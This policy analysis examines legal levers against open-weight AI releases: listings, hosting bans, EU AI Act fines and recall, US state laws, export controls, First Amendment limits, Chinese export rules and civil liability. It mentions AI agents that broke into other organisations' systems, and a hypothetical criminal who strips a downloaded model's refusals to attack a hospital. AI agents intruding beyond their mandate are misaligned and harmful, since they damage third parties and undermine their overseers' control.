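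Z.ai might have done better if it were not on the Entity List, since it is short of chips. But Moonshot, which is not on the list, is also short of chips, so the general controls on China may explain more of Z.ai's shortage than the listing does.

Z.ai's case shows that a developer can survive a listing and keep publishing strong models. It is poor evidence of whether the threat of a listing would deter a developer from publishing, because Commerce did not list Z.ai for publishing weights and never offered to remove the company if it stopped. Z.ai is already on the list, so to deter it now the US would have to threaten something worse, such as financial sanctions, or offer it a way off the list.

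### Sites that distribute weights

Hugging Face could remove K3 from its site within minutes, either under its own rules or because a court ordered it to. But other sites also host open models, including Alibaba's ModelScope in China, over which American courts have little practical power.

A developer can release model weights without hosting them on a website. Mistral published some of its early models in 2023 by posting a link to a torrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to one another. K3 is much larger, but at a gigabit per second someone could download its 1.56 terabytes in about three and a half hours. After a few people with good connections have done so, the developer can stop sharing its own copy and others can still get the file from them.

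Hugging Face has more influence before a release than after. If it announced that it would not host models that had failed an independent safety test, developers would know in advance that such a model would attract fewer users. An unknown start-up would probably care most, because much of what it gains from publishing comes from being easy to find. Moonshot, by contrast, could expect journalists and programmers to find K3 wherever it put the weights.

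### Banning American companies from serving or using a model

Commercial hosts are easier to control than download sites because they need expensive servers and paying customers. The US could bar American businesses from using a model, as officials reportedly considered in July, or fine cloud companies that run it for customers.

TikTok shows how quickly penalties on service providers can take an app offline. A 2024 law set penalties of up to $5,000 per user for app stores and hosting companies that kept supporting TikTok under Chinese ownership. When the deadline came in January 2025, the app went offline in the US for less than a day, and Apple and Google kept it out of their app stores for nearly a month. The companies restored it after the government signalled that it would not enforce the penalties. President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, and the app survived.

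Weights are harder to suppress than an app like TikTok, which depends on servers that its owner runs. They also need no updates. In 2024 the Commerce Department barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans and later from updating the copies they had. Customers could legally keep the software, but antivirus software soon loses much of its value if it cannot recognise new threats. A copy of K3 will work as well in five years as it does now, although better models will probably have replaced it.

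Presidents often use an emergency powers law to restrict foreign companies, but that law exempts "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Whether the exemption covers model weights is unsettled. Congress could avoid the question by passing a ban itself.

Even a ban that some people evade could reduce what a developer gains from publishing, because most large American companies would obey it. Suppose a start-up expects to gain $300 million from publishing its weights, $120 million of it from American customers and hosts. If it is sure that the US will ban the model, its expected gain falls to $180 million. A fine that it has an even chance of escaping would then need to be $360 million to deter it, compared with $600 million without the ban. To have this effect, the ban only has to keep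 the model out of ordinary American businesses, which were a large part of the reason Z.ai gave for publishing.

A ban on all Chinese open models would lose much of this effect. It would make publishing less attractive, but a developer would be shut out of the American market whether its model was harmless or dangerous. If the ban covered only models that had failed a safety test, a developer could keep its American customers by publishing a safer model. The US would also have to decide quickly. A ban that came months after K3's release could not have influenced Moonshot's decision to publish unless Moonshot had expected it.

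Users outside the US could ignore the ban, and hosts in other countries could go on selling access. Some Americans would presumably use those hosts or run the model themselves. Criminals would have no reason to obey, which was Amodei's objection to banning business use. A ban could also make misuse harder to notice, because an American cloud company that runs K3 can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. A foreign host may not do this, and nobody but its owner monitors a private server. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication "only at the right chokepoints", and large commercial hosts are one of the few places where anyone can still supervise a published model.

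Defenders would also lose access to useful models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to work through more than 17,000 recorded actions by OpenAI's agents, and said this took hours instead of the usual days. It ran the model on its own hardware, so none of its sensitive data had to leave the company. Uren cites this case to argue against an outright ban on foreign open-weight models, and adds that American companies also want them because they are cheap. An exemption for security work would address part of his objection, but a company under attack may not have time to apply for one.

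## Fines, market bans and criminal penalties

A government can fine a developer only for breaking a law, whereas a cloud company can drop one for almost any reason its contract allows. Hardly any law in force forbids publishing weights. Most of the laws that come close require a developer to assess its model's risks and publish certain documents, and a developer that does so can legally release the model. The maximum fines range from $1 million per violation in California to billions of euros in the EU. Both California and the EU would struggle to collect from a company with no assets outside China.

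### What the EU requires of open models

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, even if the developer is based elsewhere or charges nothing. Developers have to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those that publish the weights under a free and open-source licence only have to do the last two.

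This partial exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. These models could cause large-scale harm, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) is one of them. Their developers must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Epoch AI estimates in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), so the strongest open weights are probably above the threshold.

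Moonshot would probably not qualify for the exemption anyway. The European Commission's guidelines exclude models whose licences require a separate commercial agreement for some uses, and the K3 licence requires larger companies that sell access to models to sign one.

The Act does not ban publishing weights. But releasing a systemic-risk model without reducing its risks is itself a breach, so for these models the Act comes close to penalizing the act of publishing. The Commission would still have to show that the developer's precautions were inadequate, which could be hard because nobody can yet reliably measure how well an open model's safeguards withstand tampering.

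### What recall could mean

On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in extreme cases the Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

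The terms "withdrawal" and "recall" come from the law on ordinary products. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as a measure that aims to stop a system from reaching more users, and recall as one that aims to get it back from existing users or disable it. A developer that has published weights can partly withdraw them by deleting its own download page, but it cannot get back or disable the copies people already have. Since the definition of recall depends on a measure's aim rather than its success, the developer might comply by asking people to delete their files, though few probably would.

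A developer could still lose customers after a withdrawal order, because European cloud companies would be reluctant to keep selling access to the model, and banks and hospitals would be reluctant to use it. A developer that expected such an order would therefore have less to gain from publishing, as it would if it expected an American ban on business use.

The Commission may have a chance to act earlier. A developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the systemic-risk threshold, which can happen before training ends. The Commission's powers at that point are less clear. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says the Act's rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

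### How much the EU can fine

If a developer's safety measures are inadequate, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*:

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 0.03 × turnover

The maximum fine is €15 million for a company with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for a larger one. For a company with a turnover of €150 billion, that is €4.5 billion.

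Z.ai, with sales of $142 million in half a year, would face a maximum fine of €15 million. If Moonshot's annual recurring revenue of $1 billion became a full year's turnover, its maximum would be about $30 million. That is less than 0.2% of the rise in Moonshot's valuation between the summer and October, so even if a fine of that size had been certain, it would probably not have stopped the K3 release.

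Alibaba has annual revenue of about a trillion yuan, most of it from online shopping and other businesses unrelated to Qwen, so it could face a fine of more than €3 billion. That is probably far more than it gains by publishing one model. The fine is therefore largest for big companies with other businesses, which a much smaller fine might deter, and smallest for the start-ups with the most to gain from publishing.

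The Commission may also have trouble collecting fines from those start-ups. Chinese courts are unlikely to enforce an EU fine, so the Commission would depend on the start-ups having assets or customers in Europe. A developer planning to do business there would have a reason to pay, but one that only wanted recognition for its model could ignore the fine.

Some developers try to avoid the Act by excluding Europe. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, bars people and companies based in the EU from using the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a European product can take on the developer's duties instead. This may protect Meta from a fine, but it does not stop anyone in Europe from downloading the weights elsewhere.

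### Information requests but no known fine

On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). One set concerned safety and security, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published proper summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. Arab48 reports that some of the requests went to Chinese companies, which the Commission has not named. OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests after their agents broke into other organisations' systems.

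Hardwareluxx reported that by mid-October the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic had produced no finding of a breach and no penalty. The Commission has also not announced any fines for publishing weights. Models released before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply, but K3 does not get this extra time.

The Commission has shown that it will fine a large technology company by fining Google €890 million in July under another digital law. President Trump responded that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The threat of American retaliation makes it riskier for Europe to fine Meta, but it would not protect Moonshot.

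### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Letting outsiders copy or modify a model counts as deploying it, so these duties apply to open-weight releases too.

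California's SB 53 does not forbid releasing a dangerous model, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law, such as when a company hides an incident or breaks its own framework. If Meta had promised to keep a certain kind of model closed and then published the weights, it could owe $1 million. That penalty would do little to deter a developer that stood to gain $300 million.

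New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law drops the ban and resembles California's, though companies must report incidents within 72 hours. It lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and takes effect in January 2027.

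ChinaTalk reports estimates that no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had reached 10²⁶ operations. If so, neither law covers the leading Chinese open models, and even if one did, it is unclear whether a state could collect a penalty from their developers. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so an American company facing a penalty may expect the federal government to take its side.

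California came closer to banning dangerous releases in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have barred developers from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or help cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for a later one. They would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

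Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. A court can establish training cost more easily than the developer's gain, but a company can make far more from a release than it spent on computing. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut down the copies of a model they controlled, but not the copies other people held once the weights were public.

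### Federal bills and the August exemption

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much larger penalty in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most powerful models to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them. A developer that deployed a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day.

At that rate, a developer would lose a $300 million gain in 300 days. Unlike a one-off fine, a daily fine also gives the developer a reason to submit to the tests after the release, because doing so would stop the payments. But if a court decided that the violation ended when the weights were published, the developer might owe only one day's fine.

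Soares reports that other lawmakers want developers to have a "kill switch" for suspending or shutting down a dangerous model. Nobody can build a reliable one into published weights, since anyone who has the file can remove it. A rule covering every copy would in effect ban open-weight releases, while a rule covering only the copies under the developer's control, as SB 1047 did, would not affect published models.

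The Trump administration has so far chosen voluntary testing. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order for a programme in which companies submit advanced models to the government before release. On 4 August officials told the leading companies that open-weight models would be exempt. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the details.

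That makes it hard to tell exactly which models are exempt. Hess and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) describes an exemption for American open models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that it also covers Chinese models. All these accounts rely on unnamed sources. Xinhua adds that open models might face review later if their abilities improve sharply.

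The difference matters little for deterrence, because the programme was voluntary and an American company could have published without joining it. The September accord at the White House did not change this. The exemption does make a future penalty less believable. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it became law, which gives developers little reason to expect strict rules soon.

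### Why export law leaves published weights alone

American export controls normally do not cover published software or technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats unclassified material as published when anyone can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on, and a developer can meet that standard by posting it on the internet. BIS makes exceptions for some encryption software and some files that let a machine make gun parts, but it has made none for model weights.

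In January 2025 the Biden administration imposed export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not on published weights. The rule also covered some weights trained abroad on controlled American chips, so the US has already claimed authority over models made by foreign companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security stopped enforcing the controls in May 2025 and removed them in November 2026.

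By contrast, the order that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 treated a foreigner's access to the models as an export, even though they stayed on computers under Anthropic's control. Khawam asks what legal basis the government had for this. Commerce had revoked the order by 6 July, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen. If both positions stood, a company would need a licence to let a foreigner ask a model questions, but not to give the whole world the model. Export law could then make publishing more attractive than running a closed service.

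BIS could try to close this gap by controlling the publication of certain weights. A person who knowingly breaks export law already faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of roughly $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and bar the offender from exporting.

The civil penalty is poorly suited to free downloads, because a fine of twice the price comes to zero. The maximum would be about $375,000 if an open release counted as one violation, but 10,000 foreign downloads could in theory bring it to $3.75 billion if each counted separately. A developer's lawyers would have good grounds to dispute the larger figure, so the company might give it little weight.

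The threat of prison would probably deter executives more than fines would, because shareholders can pay a fine for them but nobody can serve their sentence. An executive who would risk $100 million of the company's money might not accept even a small chance of several years in prison. This would work mainly on companies such as Meta and Nvidia, whose executives live in the US. China would not extradite its own citizens, though charges could make it risky for them to travel abroad. Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at Vancouver airport in 2018 at America's request, and she did not get home for almost three years.

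### Licensing publication under the First Amendment

An American law that required permission to publish weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, meaning orders and licensing rules that stop speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Byron White, who voted with the majority, suggested that the government might still be able to prosecute the newspapers after publication.

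The law therefore usually lets people publish and punishes them later if they have broken a law. This protects newspapers from censors who turn out to be wrong. With dangerous weights, it rules out blocking publication, which could prevent the harm, and leaves only penalties that come too late to prevent it.

Some licensing rules can survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a state film board to decide quickly and, if it wanted to ban a film, to go to court and prove its case. The court then had to rule promptly. Under a similar rule for weights, an agency might have a few weeks to test a model before it had to allow the release or ask a judge to stop it. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether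 weights are speech.

The First Amendment also limits punishment after publication. A law that penalises speech for its message must meet strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. A law aimed at what software does usually faces an easier test. The government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. A penalty for publishing a model that can hack power stations would be far easier to defend than one for publishing a model that produces offensive opinions.

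Under federal law, distributing instructions for making a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction carries up to 20 years in prison, but only if the distributor intends someone to use them in a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient plans to. A company that publishes weights for millions of strangers usually has no such intent and does not know who will misuse them. Congress would need a different law to punish careless publication, and that law would be easier to challenge because it would not require intent.

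### Are weights speech?

The best precedents for developers come from the 1990s dispute over encryption, when the US government restricted exports of some encryption software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers learn from model weights and publish work based on them, so a developer could argue that releasing weights is also a way to communicate ideas.

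But people write and read source code, while training produces a model's weights, which mean almost nothing to a human reader. Someone who downloads K3 usually wants to run it, not study its 2.8 trillion parameters. A court might therefore see the file as more like a machine than a book.

Judges can accept that code is speech and still let the government restrict what it does. An appeals court did this in 2001 with a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. Courts could treat weights the same way, which would leave room for a narrow rule based on tests of dangerous abilities. A blanket ban on publishing large models would be much harder to defend.

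A foreign developer has a weaker claim, because foreign organisations abroad generally have no First Amendment rights, but Americans have some right to receive foreign material. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law against Chinese ownership of TikTok, accepting the government's concern about the data the app collected. Weights on a user's own computer don't send data to China by themselves, so the government would need a different argument to ban K3.

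### Beijing's power over its own developers

The Chinese government can stop Chinese developers before they publish model weights, "whether through legal or other means", as Webster puts it. Neither the EU nor the US government can easily do this. Webster infers that Chinese officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 an unacceptable risk, because they let the releases go ahead.

According to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Reuters reported in July 2026 that China's Ministry of Commerce had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports, a milder measure than a ban.

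Under the draft, exporting the weights of a leading model would require a licence. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a model would qualify if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if it had at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranked in the world's top ten on certain measures. ChinaTalk counts only four Chinese models since mid-2024 above the parameter threshold, including K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. But the top-ten test covers measures such as performance, safety, training efficiency and number of uses, so officials could apply it to many smaller models.

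The ministry also promised automatic licences for open-source releases. With these, a company could export almost as soon as it reported its plans, so the licence would be closer to a notification than a permit. But the draft says automatic licences "may" be available, and some of the detailed rules are still unpublished. Officials could therefore make exporting easy for most releases but harder for one they disliked.

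Automatic licences would not help a developer whose technology is on the prohibited list. That list includes AI that writes malicious code, adapts it to avoid detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. A model with strong offensive cyber skills might count, so developers have a reason to remove those skills before publishing.

The Chinese draft treats hosted models almost the opposite way from the American order of June. Letting foreigners use a model through an app or an API would not count as exporting technology, but installing the model on servers abroad would. That suits a country that wants to sell AI services without giving away the underlying technology. It would also be simpler for a developer with enough chips to offer a closed service than to release a model openly.

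The draft was still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), but one part took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register certain exports of the listed technologies in advance, including licences for foreigners to use a model's weights, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains. DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered by 22 October and gone ahead with open releases, according to a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, so registration evidently did not delay them for long.

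China can confiscate the illegal gains of companies that export restricted technology without permission, and fine them one to five times that amount. Serious cases can lead to criminal charges. As with American civil penalties, a fine based on gains may be small when the developer gives the model away. The government has many other ways to put pressure on a Chinese company, which may need official approval to sell shares and has staff and offices in the country.

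Moving abroad may not protect a company from Chinese penalties. Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents, had relocated to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. China still reviewed the deal and forced the companies to reverse it, ChinaTalk reports. The case concerned a sale rather than an open release, but it shows that Beijing will carry out a threat against a company that has left China, even when the buyer is a large American company.

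### Did the threat change any releases?

By mid-November several Chinese developers had become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did the same with K3.1 Pro.

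This is some of the best evidence so far that a legal threat can influence what developers publish. The changes came within weeks of a proposal that specifically covered weights and offensive cyber tools, and all these companies have good reason to obey the government that proposed it.

The timing doesn't prove that the proposal was the cause. Alibaba had closed flagship models before, apparently for commercial reasons. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models were approaching the point where they could do real harm, which would be a reason to remove their cyber skills regardless of the law. Z.ai carried out security reviews before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft appeared. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries, and other developers may have wanted to avoid similar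 publicity.

The draft could also speed up some releases. It exempts technology that is already public, so a company with a nearly finished model has a reason to publish before the final rule takes effect, as ChinaTalk points out. Beijing could have made the licence requirement immediate to prevent a rush, but it allowed a month for comments and required only registration in the meantime.

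## Civil liability for harm done with released weights

A civil claim requires a victim, whereas a regulator can fine a developer before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a criminal downloads an open model, strips out its refusals and uses it to break into a hospital's network. Equipment fails and a patient is permanently injured. Even if the police catch the criminal, he is unlikely to have enough money to pay for her care, so she sues the company that published the model.

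In the US, the patient would most likely claim negligence, meaning carelessness that injures someone. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* identifies negligence as the only part of tort law (the law of compensation for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers today. She would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, that this failure caused her injury, and that courts award damages for that kind of loss.

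### Duty and carelessness

Duty is probably the easiest part of the plaintiff's case. A company owes reasonable care to "everyone foreseeably put at risk by its activities", as an article in Lawfare puts it, so she does not need to have been a customer. Those activities include storing and releasing a model as well as building it.

Judges sometimes rule that a whole category of defendants owes no duty, because they don't want juries second-guessing ordinary business. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that a buyer has a driving licence. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in 2024 that liability should arise only from particular applications, not from the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to say developers should never be liable for misuse, but accepts that courts may have to limit the duty to avoid discouraging useful models.

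The patient then has to show that the developer was careless. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes a defence that is much stronger for open models than for closed ones. Nobody knows how to build safeguards that a user with the weights cannot remove, so the developer can argue that it did everything possible. If courts accepted this, developers would have little legal reason to include removable safeguards, although these still prevent a lot of harm.

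But the developer did not have to publish the weights. Nobel and colleagues suggest that a court could treat the release itself as careless, particularly if the developer knew it could neither control misuse nor take the weights back.

American judges often compare the burden of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If leaving hacking manuals out of the training data cost $5 million and cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2% to 1.9%, it would prevent $10 million of expected harm, and a developer that skipped it would look careless. Keeping the weights private is usually a greater burden, because the public loses whatever good the open model would have done. The same release might therefore be careless when the model is the first of its kind but reasonable a year later, when similar models are widely available.

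The patient's best evidence would probably be the developer's own tests. A company whose staff had reported that the stripped model could attack hospital networks would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. Ramakrishnan worries that this gives developers a reason not to look for dangers, or not to disclose the ones they find. A court could decide that failing to test was careless in itself, but the patient might then have to prove what the missing test would have found.

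### Tracing the harm to one model

De Gregorio (2025) explains in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* why it is hard to trace an attack to a particular open model. A criminal who runs a downloaded model on his own computer need not keep records, and he can disable watermarks, the hidden signals that identify a model's output.

Investigators can sometimes trace harm to a particular model. CrowdStrike linked a DeepSeek model to attacks in 14 countries, and police who seize a criminal's computer may find the weights on it. But those weights may be a version that several strangers have altered. If one of them trained it further on stolen hacking tools, the original developer will say that the extra training caused the harm.

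Even a perfect trace would not prove that the release made a difference. Courts usually ask whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's carelessness. If the criminal used K3 but could have done the same with GLM-5.2, Moonshot could argue that keeping K3 private would not have made the patient safer. A court might reject that argument because K3 was the model he used. The argument is weakest for the first developer to publish a model with a given ability, at least until others catch up a few months later.

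Courts have occasionally helped people who could not identify which company harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the claimants' mothers had taken DES, a drug for pregnant women, and nobody knew which manufacturer had made the pills. California's Supreme Court allowed claims against the manufacturers in proportion to their shares of the market. But those companies had all sold essentially the same drug, whereas models differ greatly in what they can do, and download counts are a poor guide to which one a criminal used.

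### The criminal in between

The developer will also argue that the criminal, not the company, injured the patient. A deliberate crime can end the responsibility of someone whose earlier carelessness contributed to the harm, but usually not if the risk of that kind of crime is what made the earlier conduct careless.

In 1999 a man paid Docusearch, an internet information broker, to find out where a young woman worked, then went there and killed her. New Hampshire's Supreme Court held in 2003 that an information broker owes a duty of care to the person whose details it sells, because stalking is a foreseeable result.

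A developer is further from the crime than Docusearch was, because it never deals with the criminal individually and can't ask why he wants the model. But it can be almost certain that some of the many people who download the model will be criminals. The patient's claim is strongest if the developer's tests had pointed to this kind of attack and a practical precaution would have prevented it.

Her claim would be much weaker if the criminal had misused an ordinary skill. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner learns to hack into a crypto wallet and empty it. He thinks it highly implausible that the developer should be liable just for making this possible.

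*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) discusses two principles for allocating responsibility that conflict when weights are released. One assigns responsibility to whoever controls the model, and the other to whoever could foresee the harm. The AI Act relaxes some of a developer's duties after release because the developer no longer has control, but the developer may have foreseen the danger beforehand. If releasing the weights was careless, the later lack of control is a poor excuse.

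### Damages and disclaimers

Courts routinely award damages for physical injuries like the patient's. The hospital would have more trouble recovering the income it lost while its systems were down, because negligence law generally does not compensate purely financial losses. Much of the damage from cybercrime is financial, so the developer might never have to pay for a large part of it. A lawyer could argue that destroyed data counts as damaged property, but a business whose data survived could not use that argument to recover lost income.

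Open licences usually supply a model "as is" and disclaim liability for defects. The disclaimer can prevent a company that downloaded the model from suing when it works badly, but it does not bind people who never accepted the licence, such as a patient harmed by the company's use of the model. A clause that forbids hacking shows that the developer considered misuse, but a jury is unlikely to see it as much of a precaution, since criminals can ignore it.

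### Lawsuits so far

The best-known suits over harmful AI behaviour concern models that companies ran themselves. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a claim against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide to proceed. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related cases. Ramakrishnan also lists several complaints against OpenAI over suicides and a killing, and one against xAI.

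No court appears to have decided a case in which a victim sued a developer because a stranger misused its published weights. Copyright owners have sued Meta and Stability AI, both of which publish weights, but mainly over their training data.

People harmed by an altered model may find it easier to sue its operator than the developer of the original. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that turned photographs of real people into fake nudes. Such sites often run altered versions of open image models, but the suit did not target the models' developers. Some of the sites have since gone offline.

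The lack of cases makes it harder for developers to judge the threat of liability. Their lawyers can describe several good defences but cannot say how a jury would react to an injured patient and an internal report that predicted the attack.

### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, an injured person would not have to prove carelessness. Someone whose dynamite sends rubble flying, or whose pet tiger bites a neighbour, has to pay for the harm even after taking reasonable precautions, because the activity is uncommon and remains dangerous however careful they are. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives these examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* and wants similar rules for frontier AI.

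Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would apply the rule to publishing weights. Courts have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell or distribute them. The rule also does not cover common activities, and publishing powerful models becomes more common as more developers learn to build them.

Ramakrishnan's policy objection is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model did while receiving only part of the benefit. The objection is especially strong for open weights, since the developer gives most of the benefit away. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would make up the difference with subsidies such as grants and prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that even a heavily subsidised developer would remove any useful ability that might lead to a lawsuit.

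Lawmakers could limit strict liability to models with dangerous abilities, but it is hard to decide which abilities count. A model that can attack a power grid by itself clearly qualifies, while one that finds flaws in complicated software may not, because defenders need that skill too.

Product liability is a narrower alternative. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, favours it because a court can examine the product for defects without investigating the developer's "often-opaque practices". But American states have not settled whether software is a product, and Ramakrishnan expects the doctrine not to cover many open releases because they involve no commercial sale. Neither form of strict liability would help the patient prove which model the criminal used.

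### The EU's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive settles part of this question. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, even when the manufacturer was not careless, and it counts software and AI systems as products. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the original release of K3 in July.

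The European Commission dropped a separate proposed law on AI liability in 2025, but the EU's product liability directive still covers AI. The directive excludes free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* therefore goes too far in claiming that Europe's rules apply neither to open-source software nor to AI.

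A company that gives its weights away does not automatically qualify for this exclusion. The directive describes free software as software that anyone may run, copy, change and pass on. The licences for K3 and Llama 4 may not meet that description, because each restricts some users.

The release must also be non-commercial, and a company can supply a product commercially without charging for it. According to the directive's explanatory notes, posting software on a public site is not commercial in itself, but supplying it for a price is. Supplying it in exchange for personal data is also commercial, with some exceptions for how the data is used. A university laboratory that publishes a model is very probably exempt. Moonshot probably isn't, because it was selling access to K3 when it published the weights. It could answer that it asked downloaders for neither money nor data, and European courts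 will have to decide whether that is enough.

Nobel and colleagues like this approach because it protects non-commercial developers and keeps responsibility with the companies that turn open models into products. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, likewise places product liability on those who deploy altered models. Under the directive, a company that substantially changes a model and markets the new version counts as its manufacturer. The criminal in the hospital case doesn't market anything, so this rule doesn't give the patient anyone else to sue.

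Under the EU Product Liability Directive, a person harmed by an altered model would have to show that the original model was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The developer will argue that a criminal's deliberate changes do not make the original model defective, just as a kitchen knife is not defective merely because someone can stab with it. It might also argue that weights are information, which the directive does not treat as a product.

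The directive makes the patient's claim easier in some ways. A court can order the developer to hand over evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely. The developer cannot use a licence to exclude its liability to her. But only individuals can claim, so the hospital could not use these rules to recover its lost income.

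Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025, which still needs parliament's approval. If a country is late, a victim there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company and has to rely on older national law, so protection may vary between countries for a while.

### When the developer cannot pay

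Even a patient with a perfect case cannot collect more than the developer owns, a limit that Shavell's formula for expected payments already includes. He called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article, and it is most serious for the largest disasters. Suppose a release has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, which is an expected harm of $200 million. Victims can prove a quarter of such cases, and the developer has $2 billion. Its expected liability is

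0.02 × 0.25 × $2 billion = $10 million

Liability will not stop a developer that values publishing at $50 million. Better evidence would raise the expected liability, but only to $40 million even if victims could prove every case. The developer would pay no more for a larger disaster, so it has no financial reason to prefer a 2% chance of $10 billion in harm to a 2% chance of $100 billion.

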